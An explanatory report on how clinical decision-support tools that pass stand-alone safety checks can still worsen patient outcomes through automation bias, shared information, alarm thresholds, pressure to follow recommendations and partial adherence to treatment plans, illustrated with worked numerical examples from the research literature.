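# When safe AI advice and a clinician's decisions combine to harm patients

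## How AI advice reaches a patient and what is checked first

Clinical decision support is software that advises a doctor, nurse or pharmacist about a particular patient and leaves the decision to them. The advice may come from rules that experts wrote or from machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in the records of past patients. Developers usually test such a tool first on stored cases, with no clinician acting on its advice. But the patient's care depends on what the clinician does after seeing the advice. Even a competent clinician using a tool that passed its tests can treat a patient worse than they would have without it.

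Decision-support tools come in several kinds. An alert interrupts the clinician with a warning. Prescribing software warns of dangerous drug combinations, and a system called TREWS warns of sepsis, a severe infection in which organs begin to fail. A risk score, such as the Epic Sepsis Model, estimates the chance that something will go wrong. A treatment recommender suggests a drug or a dose. A chatbot answers questions in ordinary language, so its output depends on how the clinician describes the case. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, distinguishes more broadly between alerts meant to trigger immediate action and "co-pilot" designs that present probabilities or ranked options for the clinician to weigh.

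### From recommendation to outcome

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) maps how advice on the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, reaches a patient. In this design, the doctor first writes down a dose and then sees the dose that a machine-learning model recommends for the same patient. The doctor then decides on a final dose, and a nurse gives the drug, often adjusting the dose at the bedside. The advice can affect the patient's blood pressure, organs or survival only after these steps. Most tools show their advice before the doctor has committed to a decision, but Jia and colleagues put the doctor's dose first so that later studies could measure how far the model's advice changed it.

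They then took one hazard, a sudden jump between one vasopressor dose and the next, and worked backwards to nineteen possible causes. Five concern the model's design and training. The others include a kinked line, a nurse's arithmetic error, test results from the wrong patient, and a doctor who accepts a sharp change from the model because of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny. Using the records of 2,160 patients, the team found that the treatment clinicians actually gave included a dangerous jump for 3% of patients, while the model's recommendations included one for 35%. After the team altered the model, its figure fell to 8%, which they accepted as close enough to clinicians' practice. Nobody measured how many of the recommended jumps a doctor would have stopped.

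### Testing the tool alone

A test of this sort is a component-level check, meaning that it measures the safety or accuracy of the AI with no clinician acting on its output. For a risk score, the check usually covers discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks patients. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who went on to have the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates, so about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the outcome. A score can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated score would leave the ranking unchanged but make the predicted risks too low.

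Some tools fail at this stage. According to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, independent researchers found that the widely used Epic Sepsis Model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Any harm from a tool this inaccurate could be explained by its errors, without considering how clinicians and the tool work together, but harm is harder to explain when the tool has passed its checks.

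Checks are harder to design for a treatment recommender, because often nobody knows the right answer. The AI Clinician, which a laboratory at Imperial College London published in 2018, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. It learned from 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. It divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns each block to one of 750 patient states and produces a dose of each drug. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for the choices that earn the most reward. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

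Specialists disagree about the best dose in sepsis but agree much more about which doses are dangerous, so Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) checked for dangerous doses in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazards, each a gross underdose or overdose, and counted how often clinicians and the AI Clinician chose them for the same recorded patients. The table gives the main thresholds. Mean arterial pressure is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. Both are in millimetres of mercury.

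| Hazard | Patient's condition | Dose that counts as hazardous | Share of such moments when clinicians chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure left untreated | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% |
| Too much vasopressor | Arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Fluid withheld | Arterial pressure 55 or less, venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 53.8% |
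| Too much fluid | Arterial pressure 75 or more, venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician chose the hazardous dose less often than clinicians in three of the four situations. The difference was not statistically significant for withheld fluid. Over 984,269 recorded decision points, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous choices and the AI Clinician made 20,079. Retraining the model with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice reduced its count to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians'.

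The improvement is real but modest, and there are reasons to discount it a little. The counts come from the same data used for training. Festor and colleagues also point out that a doctor may deliberately push blood pressure abnormally high after certain brain haemorrhages, so some of the clinicians' "hazardous" choices were probably intentional. To pass, the model had to choose dangerous doses less often than clinicians did. The safer model still recommended one at 1.9% of decision points, and a clinician at the bedside would have to catch each of them.

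The test did not measure whether clinicians would catch unsafe recommendations, because no clinician saw any recommendations. The team also did not assess what happened to patients after the choices it labelled safe or unsafe. Festor and colleagues call the approach "necessary but not sufficient" and leave the reactions of bedside staff to later work. In the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), two of them announced the next stage, which would put real doctors in a simulated intensive care unit. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues reported the results in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025).

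### Worse than the clinician alone

In this report, interaction harm is a worse decision or outcome than the clinician would have reached without the tool, caused by how the tool and clinician affect each other, even though the tool passed its component-level check. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) makes this comparison precise for software that shortens a list of possible answers and requires the user to choose from the shorter list. For each case, *a* is 1 if the person would be right alone and 0 if not, and *t* is 1 if the person would be right with the tool and 0 if not. The harm is max(0, *a* − *t*), which equals 1 only when the person would be right alone but wrong with the tool, for instance because the shorter list omits the correct answer.

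Because the formula never goes below zero, a benefit in one case cannot cancel a harm in another. In an invented example, a doctor working alone is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. With a tool, the doctor gets 90 of the other 200 cases right but 40 of the original 800 wrong. Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but 40 patients are worse off. Straitouri and colleagues found this kind of trade-off between accuracy and harm when they tested their method on data from two experiments with people.

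A doctor cannot judge the same case afresh both with and without the tool, so most studies measure average effects. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that if the human sees the recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases, the difference in error rates between those cases and the rest measures the tool's net effect. In their trial of bail hearings in Wisconsin, a risk assessment did not change the judge's error rate, partly because the judge went against its recommendation in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. For some outcomes, the recommendations alone would have produced more errors than the judge did.

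The comparison with the AI alone matters to someone deciding whether to do without the human. Most hospitals are choosing between a clinician with the tool and a clinician without it, which is also the comparison that *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* recommends for clinical practice. A clinician with the tool can do better than the clinician alone but worse than the AI alone, or the reverse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI in all fields. The combinations beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combinations fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever partner was better alone. If the AI was the better partner, the combination missed a possible improvement but left nobody worse off than before the tool arrived.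 Suppose instead that a doctor alone is right in 90 cases out of 100, the tool alone in 70, and the two together in 80. The pair beats the AI, but ten more patients in every hundred get a wrong decision than with the doctor alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this "impairment".

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, found positive results in 76 of the 87 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI. But an average result can be positive even when there are losses like the 40 in the example above, and few studies look for such losses.

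### Three forms of interaction harm

Sound-advice harm occurs when a recommendation is acceptable by itself but the way the clinician acts on it harms the patient. In a hypothetical case, a patient takes drug A for high blood pressure, and the AI tool suggests replacing it with drug B. Either drug alone would be safe. The doctor adds B but keeps A, and the patient collapses when her blood pressure drops. Without the tool, the doctor would have left her on A. A reviewer who checks the recommendation afterwards will find nothing wrong with it.

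The AI Clinician's check also allows this, because it scored the two doses as a pair. Suppose the model recommends almost no fluid and a moderate dose of vasopressor for a patient with very low blood pressure. The check counts this recommendation as free of the first hazard in the table, untreated low blood pressure, because the vasopressor is the treatment. A doctor who would otherwise have given plenty of fluid follows the advice on fluid but holds off on the vasopressor, which leaves the patient's low blood pressure untreated.

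Missed-error harm begins with wrong advice. Every useful tool makes some mistakes, and a component-level check allows a certain rate of them. The harm occurs when a clinician misses a mistake because the tool has changed how they check. In a hypothetical case, a doctor who normally inspects every rib on a chest X-ray starts using software that is very good at marking fractures. After some months, the doctor looks mainly at the marks and sends home a patient with an unmarked fracture that the old routine would have found.

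Automation bias is the main suspected cause of this harm. Researchers first described it in aviation, and they divide its consequences into two kinds. An error of commission is doing something that should not be done, such as following a wrong recommendation. An error of omission is failing to do something that should be done, typically because the tool gave no prompt. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both against an unaided baseline. They gave 120 senior medical students nine prescribing scenarios, each with one seriously unsuitable drug on the list. With no alerts, the students missed the unsuitable drug in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts reduced this to 8.3%. When the software failed to flag the unsuitable drug and wrongly flagged a safe one, the students missed the unsuitable drug in 77.8% of scenarios (omission). They withheld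 the safe drug in 64.3% (commission), compared with 7.4% with no alerts. These errors occurred even though the students had access to a drug reference and had been told to double-check.

The participants were students, and the test was harsh because the software was wrong in two ways at once. If the students reacted the same way whatever the error rate, the software would have to fail in about 59% of scenarios before they missed more bad drugs with it than without it. Far below that rate, it would help on average but still make things worse in the scenarios where it failed. The students' reactions would probably change with the error rate, though. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people monitor a system less closely the more reliable it is. Carelessness isn't the only cause of such errors. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people followed wrong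 advice after looking at all the information that contradicted it.

Festor and colleagues followed the AMLAS method. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) explicitly limit the method to the machine-learning component. They do tell developers to consider automation bias when setting safety requirements, and in their cancer-screening example they take account of how much human checking is in place when setting the acceptable error rate. If clinicians check less once they have the tool, the rate set beforehand is too lenient.

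In altered-answer harm, the clinician's own input makes the AI's answer worse than it was in testing. This is probably most likely with chatbots. In a last invented case, a chatbot in the developer's test is given only a written account of a sudden, severe headache, and it puts bleeding around the brain at the top of its list of possible causes. A doctor later enters the same account but adds that it looks like migraine, and the chatbot agrees and suggests migraine treatment. The doctor was about to order a scan to be safe, but mistakes the agreement for an independent second opinion and decides against it.

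## Probability models of a clinician checking an AI

A developer who relies on clinicians to catch an AI tool's mistakes needs to estimate how many mistakes they will miss. The simplest estimate multiplies the AI's error rate by the clinicians' error rate. If the AI is wrong for 5% of patients and clinicians working alone are wrong for 10%, both should be wrong for 0.5%, or 5 patients in 1,000. This estimate is usually too low because the same patients tend to be hard for both, and clinicians may decide differently once they have seen the AI's output.

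### Cases that are hard for both

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, borrowed their mathematics from engineering research on backup systems, where a spare component is of little use if it fails at the same time as the main one. They applied it to software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-ray images that clinicians use to screen for breast cancer. A specialist, called a reader, looks at the images and the marks and decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. If the reader and the software search the images separately, the chance that both overlook a cancer is

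P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

For each case, the software's difference is its chance of missing that case minus its average chance over all cases, and the reader's difference is calculated the same way. The covariance is the product of these two differences, averaged over all cases. It is positive if the same cases are hard for both, and negative if the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other. When it is negative, multiplying the two average chances overstates the risk that both miss a case.

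The invented example below keeps the average error rates of 5% and 10% but divides the patients into easy and hard cases.

| Type of case | Share of patients | AI wrong | Clinician wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Hard | 20% | 17% | 30% | 5.1% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 10% | 1.1% |

Both are wrong for 11 patients in 1,000, more than twice the simple estimate. The covariance accounts for the extra 6.

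This calculation still assumes that the AI doesn't influence how the clinician judges each case. Strigini and colleagues doubted that this was true of mammography. Readers were supposed to examine the images before looking at the software's marks, but nothing forced them to. Even a reader who followed the instructions might judge a shadow differently because the software had marked it.

### How the tool changes the clinician's error rate

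Strigini and colleagues therefore built a more general model, which allows the tool to influence the reader in any way. It separates the cases that the AI gets right from those it gets wrong:

P(clinician wrong) = P(AI right) × P(clinician wrong, given AI right) + P(AI wrong) × P(clinician wrong, given AI wrong)

Suppose an AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 patients. Clinicians working alone make errors on 10% of the patients the AI gets right and 10% of those it gets wrong. With the AI, those rates become 4% and 40%.

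| | Errors where AI is right (950 patients) | Errors where AI is wrong (50 patients) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clinician with AI | 38 | 20 | 58 |

The covariance here is zero if the clinicians don't see the AI's output, so multiplying the two error rates correctly predicts 5 joint errors. The number rises to 20 once they see it.

Total errors still fall by 42% with the tool, but whether patients are better off overall depends on how harmful the errors are. The tool prevents 57 errors where the AI is right and adds 15 where it is wrong, so it prevents 3.8 errors for each one it adds. If an added error does more than 3.8 times as much harm as a prevented one, the team does more harm than the clinician alone. This could happen if the AI fails mainly on a rare disease that kills quickly, while most of the errors it prevents are minor.

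In this example, if all errors are equally harmful and clinicians keep reacting the same way, the team makes more errors than the clinician alone once the AI is wrong on more than one patient in six. Even a perfect AI would leave the team with a 4% error rate.

A hospital that recorded only assisted decisions would see error rates of 4% and 40%, but it could not conclude from them that the AI had misled anyone. The same gap could appear if the AI failed on the hardest patients, whom clinicians would often have got wrong anyway. The example rules this out because the unaided error rate is 10% in both groups. A real study would also need clinicians to judge similar cases without the tool.

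A probability model of a clinician checking an AI would need to separate different kinds of case. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with made-up but realistic numbers for cancers that are easy or difficult to see. The software misses 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. Readers miss 14% of the easy cancers that the software has marked and 18% of those it has not, so the marks make little difference. They miss 40% of the difficult cancers that are marked and 90% of those that are not. If nine cancers in ten are easy, readers using the software miss 18.9% of all cancers.

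Suppose the developers can cut the software's misses by 90% on either easy or difficult cancers, but not both. Improving it on easy cancers lowers the readers' overall miss rate to 18.7%, while improving it on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Testing the software alone would favour the wrong improvement, because it would miss 4.7% of cancers after the improvement on easy cases and 6.7% after the improvement on difficult ones.

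To estimate the model's error rates, researchers need many cases in which the AI fails, but a good tool rarely fails. A British trial of mammography software included only about 16 cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled a set of cases in which the software failed on 20 of 30 cancers. When the software left the images of a cancer entirely unmarked, readers using it recalled 21% of the cancers, compared with 46% for a separate group without it. The team did not assign readers to the groups at random, because they added the second group only after the first results surprised them. The high failure rate may also have affected how readers behaved.

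In the original trial, 50 readers judged the same 180 mammograms with and without the software, and its average effect was close to zero. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the results, allowing for each reader's skill and each cancer's difficulty, measured by how many unaided readers had missed it. The software raised detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less skilled readers, but lowered detection of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points among the six most skilled. The loss was measured in only six readers, and the researchers chose the cut-offs for skill and difficulty after looking at the data, so it needs to be confirmed with new readers and cases.

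Even good estimates may become outdated. Strigini and colleagues point out that as readers get used to a tool, they may grow complacent or get better at spotting its failures. Either would change the error rates, so researchers would have to measure them again after months of use.

### The best threshold for an alarm

An alarm can mistakenly sound for a healthy patient or fail to sound for a sick one. Its designer trades these errors against each other by choosing a threshold, the level of risk at which the alarm sounds. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this choice for aircraft cockpits, power plants and automated factories, where an alarm prompts a person to check the data and decide whether the problem is real.

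Sorkin and Woods used signal detection theory, which separately describes how well a person or device can tell a signal from noise and how much evidence it takes to trigger a "yes" (the threshold). Designers usually choose the threshold that best balances detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the alarm and the person together, because the best one depends on the person's strategy for checking and on their workload. *Adjusting Alerting Thresholds* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) gives the example of a smoke alarm that reacts to the faintest smoke. It misses almost no fires, but people may start to ignore it and end up at greater risk.

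In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 hospital patients have sepsis. With a low threshold, an alarm sounds for 45 of them and for 300 other patients. With a high threshold, it sounds for 40 of them and for 60 others. If a missed case counts as 60 and a false alarm as 1, the errors total 600 with the low threshold and 660 with the high one, so the low threshold is better when the alarm is judged alone. But suppose the nurse who responds has time to check only 200 alarms, can't tell in advance which are real, and looks for sepsis only after an alarm. With the low threshold, she checks 200 of the 345 alarms and finds about 26 of the patients with sepsis. With the high threshold, she checks all 100 alarms and finds 40.

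The two thresholds can differ even when the clinician is not overworked. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives an example in which the user has plenty of time and makes perfect use of the advice. In medical terms, a doctor gets one score from examining the patient, and an algorithm gets another from the patient's records. Each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the patient has the disease if the two add up to at least 1. The algorithm tells the doctor only whether to test.

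Suppose missing the disease is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary test. An algorithm deciding alone should order a test whenever its score is above 0.1. But if it only advises the doctor, the best cutoff is 0.5, because a recommendation that divides the patients evenly carries the most information about the algorithm's score, and the doctor can weigh the harms when deciding. A cutoff of 0.5 halves the doctor's expected loss, while a cutoff of 0.1 reduces it by only 18%.

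Fewer false alarms are not always better. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) describes two experiments in which student pilots did a steering task while watching a display for possible collisions, helped by an alert that was wrong about a quarter of the time. The alert produced as many misses as false alarms in one experiment, and four false alarms for every miss in the other. The pilots with more false alarms responded less readily to the alert, but they judged collisions more accurately and steered better. With fewer misses to worry about, they could probably pay less attention to the display when there was no alert.

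Finding the best threshold therefore requires testing the alarm and its users together. A hospital could keep the model the same, randomly assign different thresholds to different wards, and compare how many sick patients and how many healthy ones received treatment. Letting staff adjust the threshold may not work. According to *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, users often cannot find the best threshold, partly because they react strongly to false alarms and partly because they lack the necessary information.

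### When clinician and alarm rely on the same information

An alarm is most useful when it draws on evidence that the clinician doesn't have. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) calculated the most that a yes-or-no alarm could add if its information were entirely separate from the user's and the user gave it exactly the right weight. Even then, the gains are modest. Converted into AUC, their results imply that a person with an AUC of 0.76 would reach about 0.82 with an equally good alarm and about 0.78 with a weaker alarm whose AUC was 0.64.

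A user who ignores the weaker alarm loses only its small benefit, but one who trusts it too much does worse than they would alone, and that loss can easily exceed the benefit. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people tended to give good alarms too little weight and worthless ones too much. This evidence suggests that poor alarms are the greater danger, although people also lose much of the value of good alarms by trusting them too little.

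In practice, the alarm and the user often use much of the same data, which further reduces the possible benefit. Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested this by having a person and an automated alarm monitor a system for faults while the person also did a tracking task. The two received separate information, partly overlapping information or the same information. As the overlap increased, the person and alarm together became worse at telling faults from normal operation. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the overlap was large, which Elvers and Elrif thought was probably more common in real life.

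A user who overlooks the overlap may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, and a doctor sees a shadow on the X-ray that multiplies the odds by five, raising the probability to 36%. An AI that has analysed only the same X-ray then flags the same shadow. If the flag adds nothing new, the probability should stay at 36%. A doctor who treats it as independent evidence multiplies the odds by five again and arrives at 74%.

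Professional radiologists made this kind of mistake in an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They treated the AI's predictions as statistically independent of their own information. They also gave the predictions too little weight, which has the opposite effect when the AI and the radiologist agree. On average, the predictions did not improve their performance, but extra information about the patient's background did. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

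A hospital can measure the overlap before it introduces a tool by having clinicians and the AI judge the same patients separately. It should compare their errors separately for patients with and without the disease. Otherwise, two good judges would appear to overlap because both are usually right. Meyer and Kuchar's calculation also assumes that an alarm doesn't change how clinicians look at the evidence, which this test can't check. They cite an experiment suggesting that people may examine the evidence more carefully after an alert.

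### When overruling the algorithm feels risky

A doctor may judge the evidence correctly and still follow bad advice. McLaughlin and Spiess model a doctor who fears worse personal consequences for a mistake made against the algorithm's recommendation. They call this a recommendation-dependent preference, because the recommendation changes both what the doctor knows and how bad a mistake feels.

Suppose again that an unnecessary test carries a loss of 1 and a missed disease a loss of 9. The doctor should order the test if the probability of disease is above 10%. Now suppose the algorithm recommends testing, and the doctor expects an extra personal loss of 10 if an untested patient turns out to be ill. The doctor's threshold for ordering the test falls to 1/(1 + 9 + 10), or 5%.

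Suppose a patient's probability of disease is 7% after the doctor has taken the recommendation into account. The patient's expected loss is 0.93 with the test and 0.63 without it, so the patient is better off without it. But the doctor's expected loss from not testing is 0.07 × 19, or 1.33, so the doctor orders the test. This can be sound-advice harm, since the recommendation may have been reasonable given the information available to the algorithm.

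The extra cost could come from an audit or a malpractice claim, in which a doctor who ignored a recommendation has more to explain. An unnecessary test is much less likely to lead to either. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive such a cost from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If the doctor treats the recommended action as the starting point and feels losses twice as strongly as gains, the extra cost of a mistake equals its original cost.

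If doctors had no such fear and interpreted the advice correctly, a recommendation could never make their decisions worse on average. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that when doctors do have this fear, there are settings in which every rule for recommending one of two actions leads to worse decisions than giving no recommendation. The clearest case is a doctor who already has all the information the algorithm uses, because the advice then only adds pressure.

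One remedy is for the algorithm to recommend the test less often than it would order the test if it decided alone. Another is to let the algorithm answer "don't know" in borderline cases. As long as doctors feel no pressure from that answer, there is always a way to use it that does at least as well on average as the doctor or the algorithm alone. To find it, the designer would need to know a lot about how doctors respond.

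The model assumes that doctors and designers agree on how bad an unnecessary test and a missed disease are. If doctors were already ordering too few tests, pressure to follow the algorithm could help their patients. The model also assumes that doctors understand how reliable the advice is. This makes it hard to test with ordinary hospital records, because a doctor who follows too many recommendations may be afraid to overrule the algorithm or may overestimate its accuracy.

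An experiment could separate these explanations by showing all doctors the same risk score, adding an explicit recommendation for a randomly chosen half, and asking everyone to estimate the probability of disease before deciding. If both groups gave the same estimates but the doctors who saw the recommendation ordered more tests, the recommendation must have changed something other than their beliefs about the patient. Alex Albright's 2023 study of bail decisions, which McLaughlin and Spiess cite, provides some evidence for such an effect. Albright isolated the effect of the recommendations themselves and found that they changed how judges weighed risks.

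## Mathematical proofs that sound advice can do harm

Two mathematical proofs show that patients can be harmed even when an algorithm recommends the best treatment plan or makes accurate predictions. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study a doctor who carries out only part of an algorithm's treatment plan. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, study a hospital that uses predictions of survival to decide whom to treat. Both proofs identify conditions for harm, but because they concern simplified, imaginary patients, they can't show how common it is.

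### Following part of a plan

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe treatment as a Markov decision process. At each step, the patient is in one of a fixed list of states, such as "stable" or "in shock", and the doctor chooses an action. The chance of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. Each step also has a reward, a number that measures how well treatment is going. A policy names an action for every state, and its return is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.5, for example, each step of delay halves a reward's value.

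The doctor has a usual policy, and the algorithm recommends a different one. At each step, the doctor follows the recommendation with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise does what they would usually do:

policy carried out = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show with a five-state example that the return of this mixture need not lie between the returns of the two policies. They suggest that one of the states could represent a newly introduced treatment, and the medical labels below extend that idea.

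From the starting state, the patient gets either a new drug or a familiar one. The doctor's follow-up then determines whether the patient recovers or permanently declines. The reward is 0.1 for a step on the new drug, 1 for each step in recovery, and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.5, recovery is worth 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + ... = 0.50, and the new drug adds 0.05.

The doctor's usual practice is to give the familiar drug with the right follow-up, for a return of 0.50. The algorithm recommends the new drug with the right follow-up, for a return of 0.55. The doctor's usual follow-up is wrong for the new drug, but this has never mattered because the doctor has never prescribed that drug. The algorithm's instruction for patients on the familiar drug is also wrong, but this doesn't lower the return of the algorithm's plan because no patient gets the familiar drug if the doctor follows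 the plan.

| Drug | Follow-up | Result | Return | Chance at 50% adherence | Chance at 90% adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New (recommended) | Recommended | Recovery | 0.55 | 25% | 81% |
| New (recommended) | Usual | Decline | 0.05 | 25% | 9% |
| Familiar (usual) | Recommended | Decline | 0 | 25% | 9% |
| Familiar (usual) | Usual | Recovery | 0.50 | 25% | 1% |
| Expected return | | | | 0.275 | 0.455 |

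A doctor who follows half of the recommendations gets a return of 0.275, little more than half the return from usual practice. Even at 90% adherence, the patient would be better off without the algorithm. In general, the return is 0.50 + θ(θ − 0.95), so the plan beats usual practice only if the doctor follows more than 95% of the recommendations. Adherence is often much lower, as in the bail trial described earlier. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71% of the time.

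The algorithm's plan includes a bad instruction for patients on the familiar drug. Correcting it raises the return at 50% adherence from 0.275 to 0.40, which is still below usual practice, and the plan then breaks even at 90% adherence. The bad instruction caused just over half of the loss at 50% adherence. The rest is sound-advice harm in the strict sense, because every instruction in the corrected plan is the best one for the patient's state.

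The harm also depends on doctors mixing the two policies within one patient's treatment. Suppose doctors follow 80% of the original plan's recommendations. The average return is 0.54 if they follow the whole plan for 80% of patients and ignore it for the rest, but 0.38 if they decide separately at each step whether to follow it. A hospital that knew only the overall adherence rate could not tell which of these was happening.

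### The size of the loss

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss has no upper limit. For any adherence level between 0 and 100%, and any number, however large, they construct a case in which partly following the best plan does worse than usual practice by at least that number. They use the same five states but move the discount factor towards 1, so that the distant future counts almost as much as the present. With a factor of 0.99, recovery is worth about 98 instead of 0.50, while the new drug still adds only about 0.1. A doctor with 50% adherence then gets a return of about 49.

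This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the units of reward are arbitrary. The share of the return that the patient loses is more informative, and in this example it never exceeds one half. The share lost could be larger with longer plans. If a plan had ten steps and departing from any of them ruined the result, a doctor with 90% adherence at each step would complete it for only 35% of patients.

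Partial adherence can also help. Suppose the state labelled "decline" is instead a better form of recovery, worth 2 per step rather than 0. Patients can reach it through the new drug with the doctor's usual follow-up, or through the familiar drug with the algorithm's follow-up. Neither policy alone gets them there, because the doctor never prescribes the new drug and the algorithm never recommends the familiar one. At 50% adherence, the return is about 0.78, compared with 0.50 for usual practice and 0.55 for the algorithm's full plan. Partial adherence can improve on both policies only because neither is the best possible. The best policy, the new drug with the usual follow-up, returns 1.05.

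The doctor in this model departs from the plan for no reason. Real doctors often have a reason, such as a side effect that the algorithm has no record of. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) starts from the observation that people often have relevant information that is hard to encode in a dataset, and that they can use it to outperform an algorithm that learned from perfect experiments. The five-state example probably exaggerates the danger when doctors depart from a plan for good reasons. It is more realistic for doctors who follow the first step of an unfamiliar treatment and then fall back on habit, or who follow only part of a chatbot's plan.

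### Advice that allows for partial adherence

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose fixing this problem by choosing the advice that works best for a doctor who will follow only some of it. For each state, the designer replaces the effect of an action with the effect of recommending it. The doctor takes the recommended action with probability θ and the usual action otherwise. This produces a new Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve as easily as the old one.

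In the five-state example, the best advice is to continue with usual practice when adherence is below 90% and to follow the corrected plan when it is above 90%. More generally, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that adherence-aware advice never does worse than usual practice, and that its return never falls as adherence rises. They also prove that, in every case, the ordinary best plan is also the best advice once adherence exceeds some level below 100%.

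Designers can ignore adherence when one decision doesn't affect the next, as when separate patients each need a single decision. The best advice is then the same at every adherence level, although patients still benefit less if doctors ignore it. The result therefore matters most for treatments with many steps, such as adjusting fluids and vasopressors in sepsis, and much less for reading a single X-ray.

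Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also tried their method on a somewhat more realistic patient model, with five levels of severity and a risk of death. At each step, the doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose of a drug. Higher doses improve the patient's chances but carry a lower reward because they are more invasive. The best plan is a low dose at the two mildest levels and a high dose at the three most severe. If the doctor's usual practice is to give everyone a low dose, recommending this plan without allowing for the doctor's adherence loses up to 6.5% of the return that adherence-aware advice would achieve. The loss is at most 1% if the usual dose is medium and close to zero if it is high.

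These losses are much smaller than those in the five-state example. They are also measured against the best possible advice rather than usual practice, so they don't show that this patient would have been better off without the algorithm.

To use the method, a designer must know what doctors usually do and how often they follow advice. Adherence is hard to measure because when the algorithm recommends what the doctor would have done anyway, nobody can tell from the records whether the doctor followed the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that a designer who knows only a range should plan for the lowest adherence level in it. In the five-state example, if adherence could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, the safe advice is to keep to usual practice.

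Adherence may also depend on the situation. Doctors might be more likely to ignore an algorithm when a patient is critically ill, for example, and the method can handle this if the designer knows the adherence level for each state. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) goes further by letting the probability of each action depend on both the advice and the circumstances. In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), recommendations also affect people's engagement, and so how likely they are to follow later ones. It can then be worth recommending something with no direct benefit that keeps them motivated. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) adapts the method to cases where the algorithm must learn the effects of actions as it goes.

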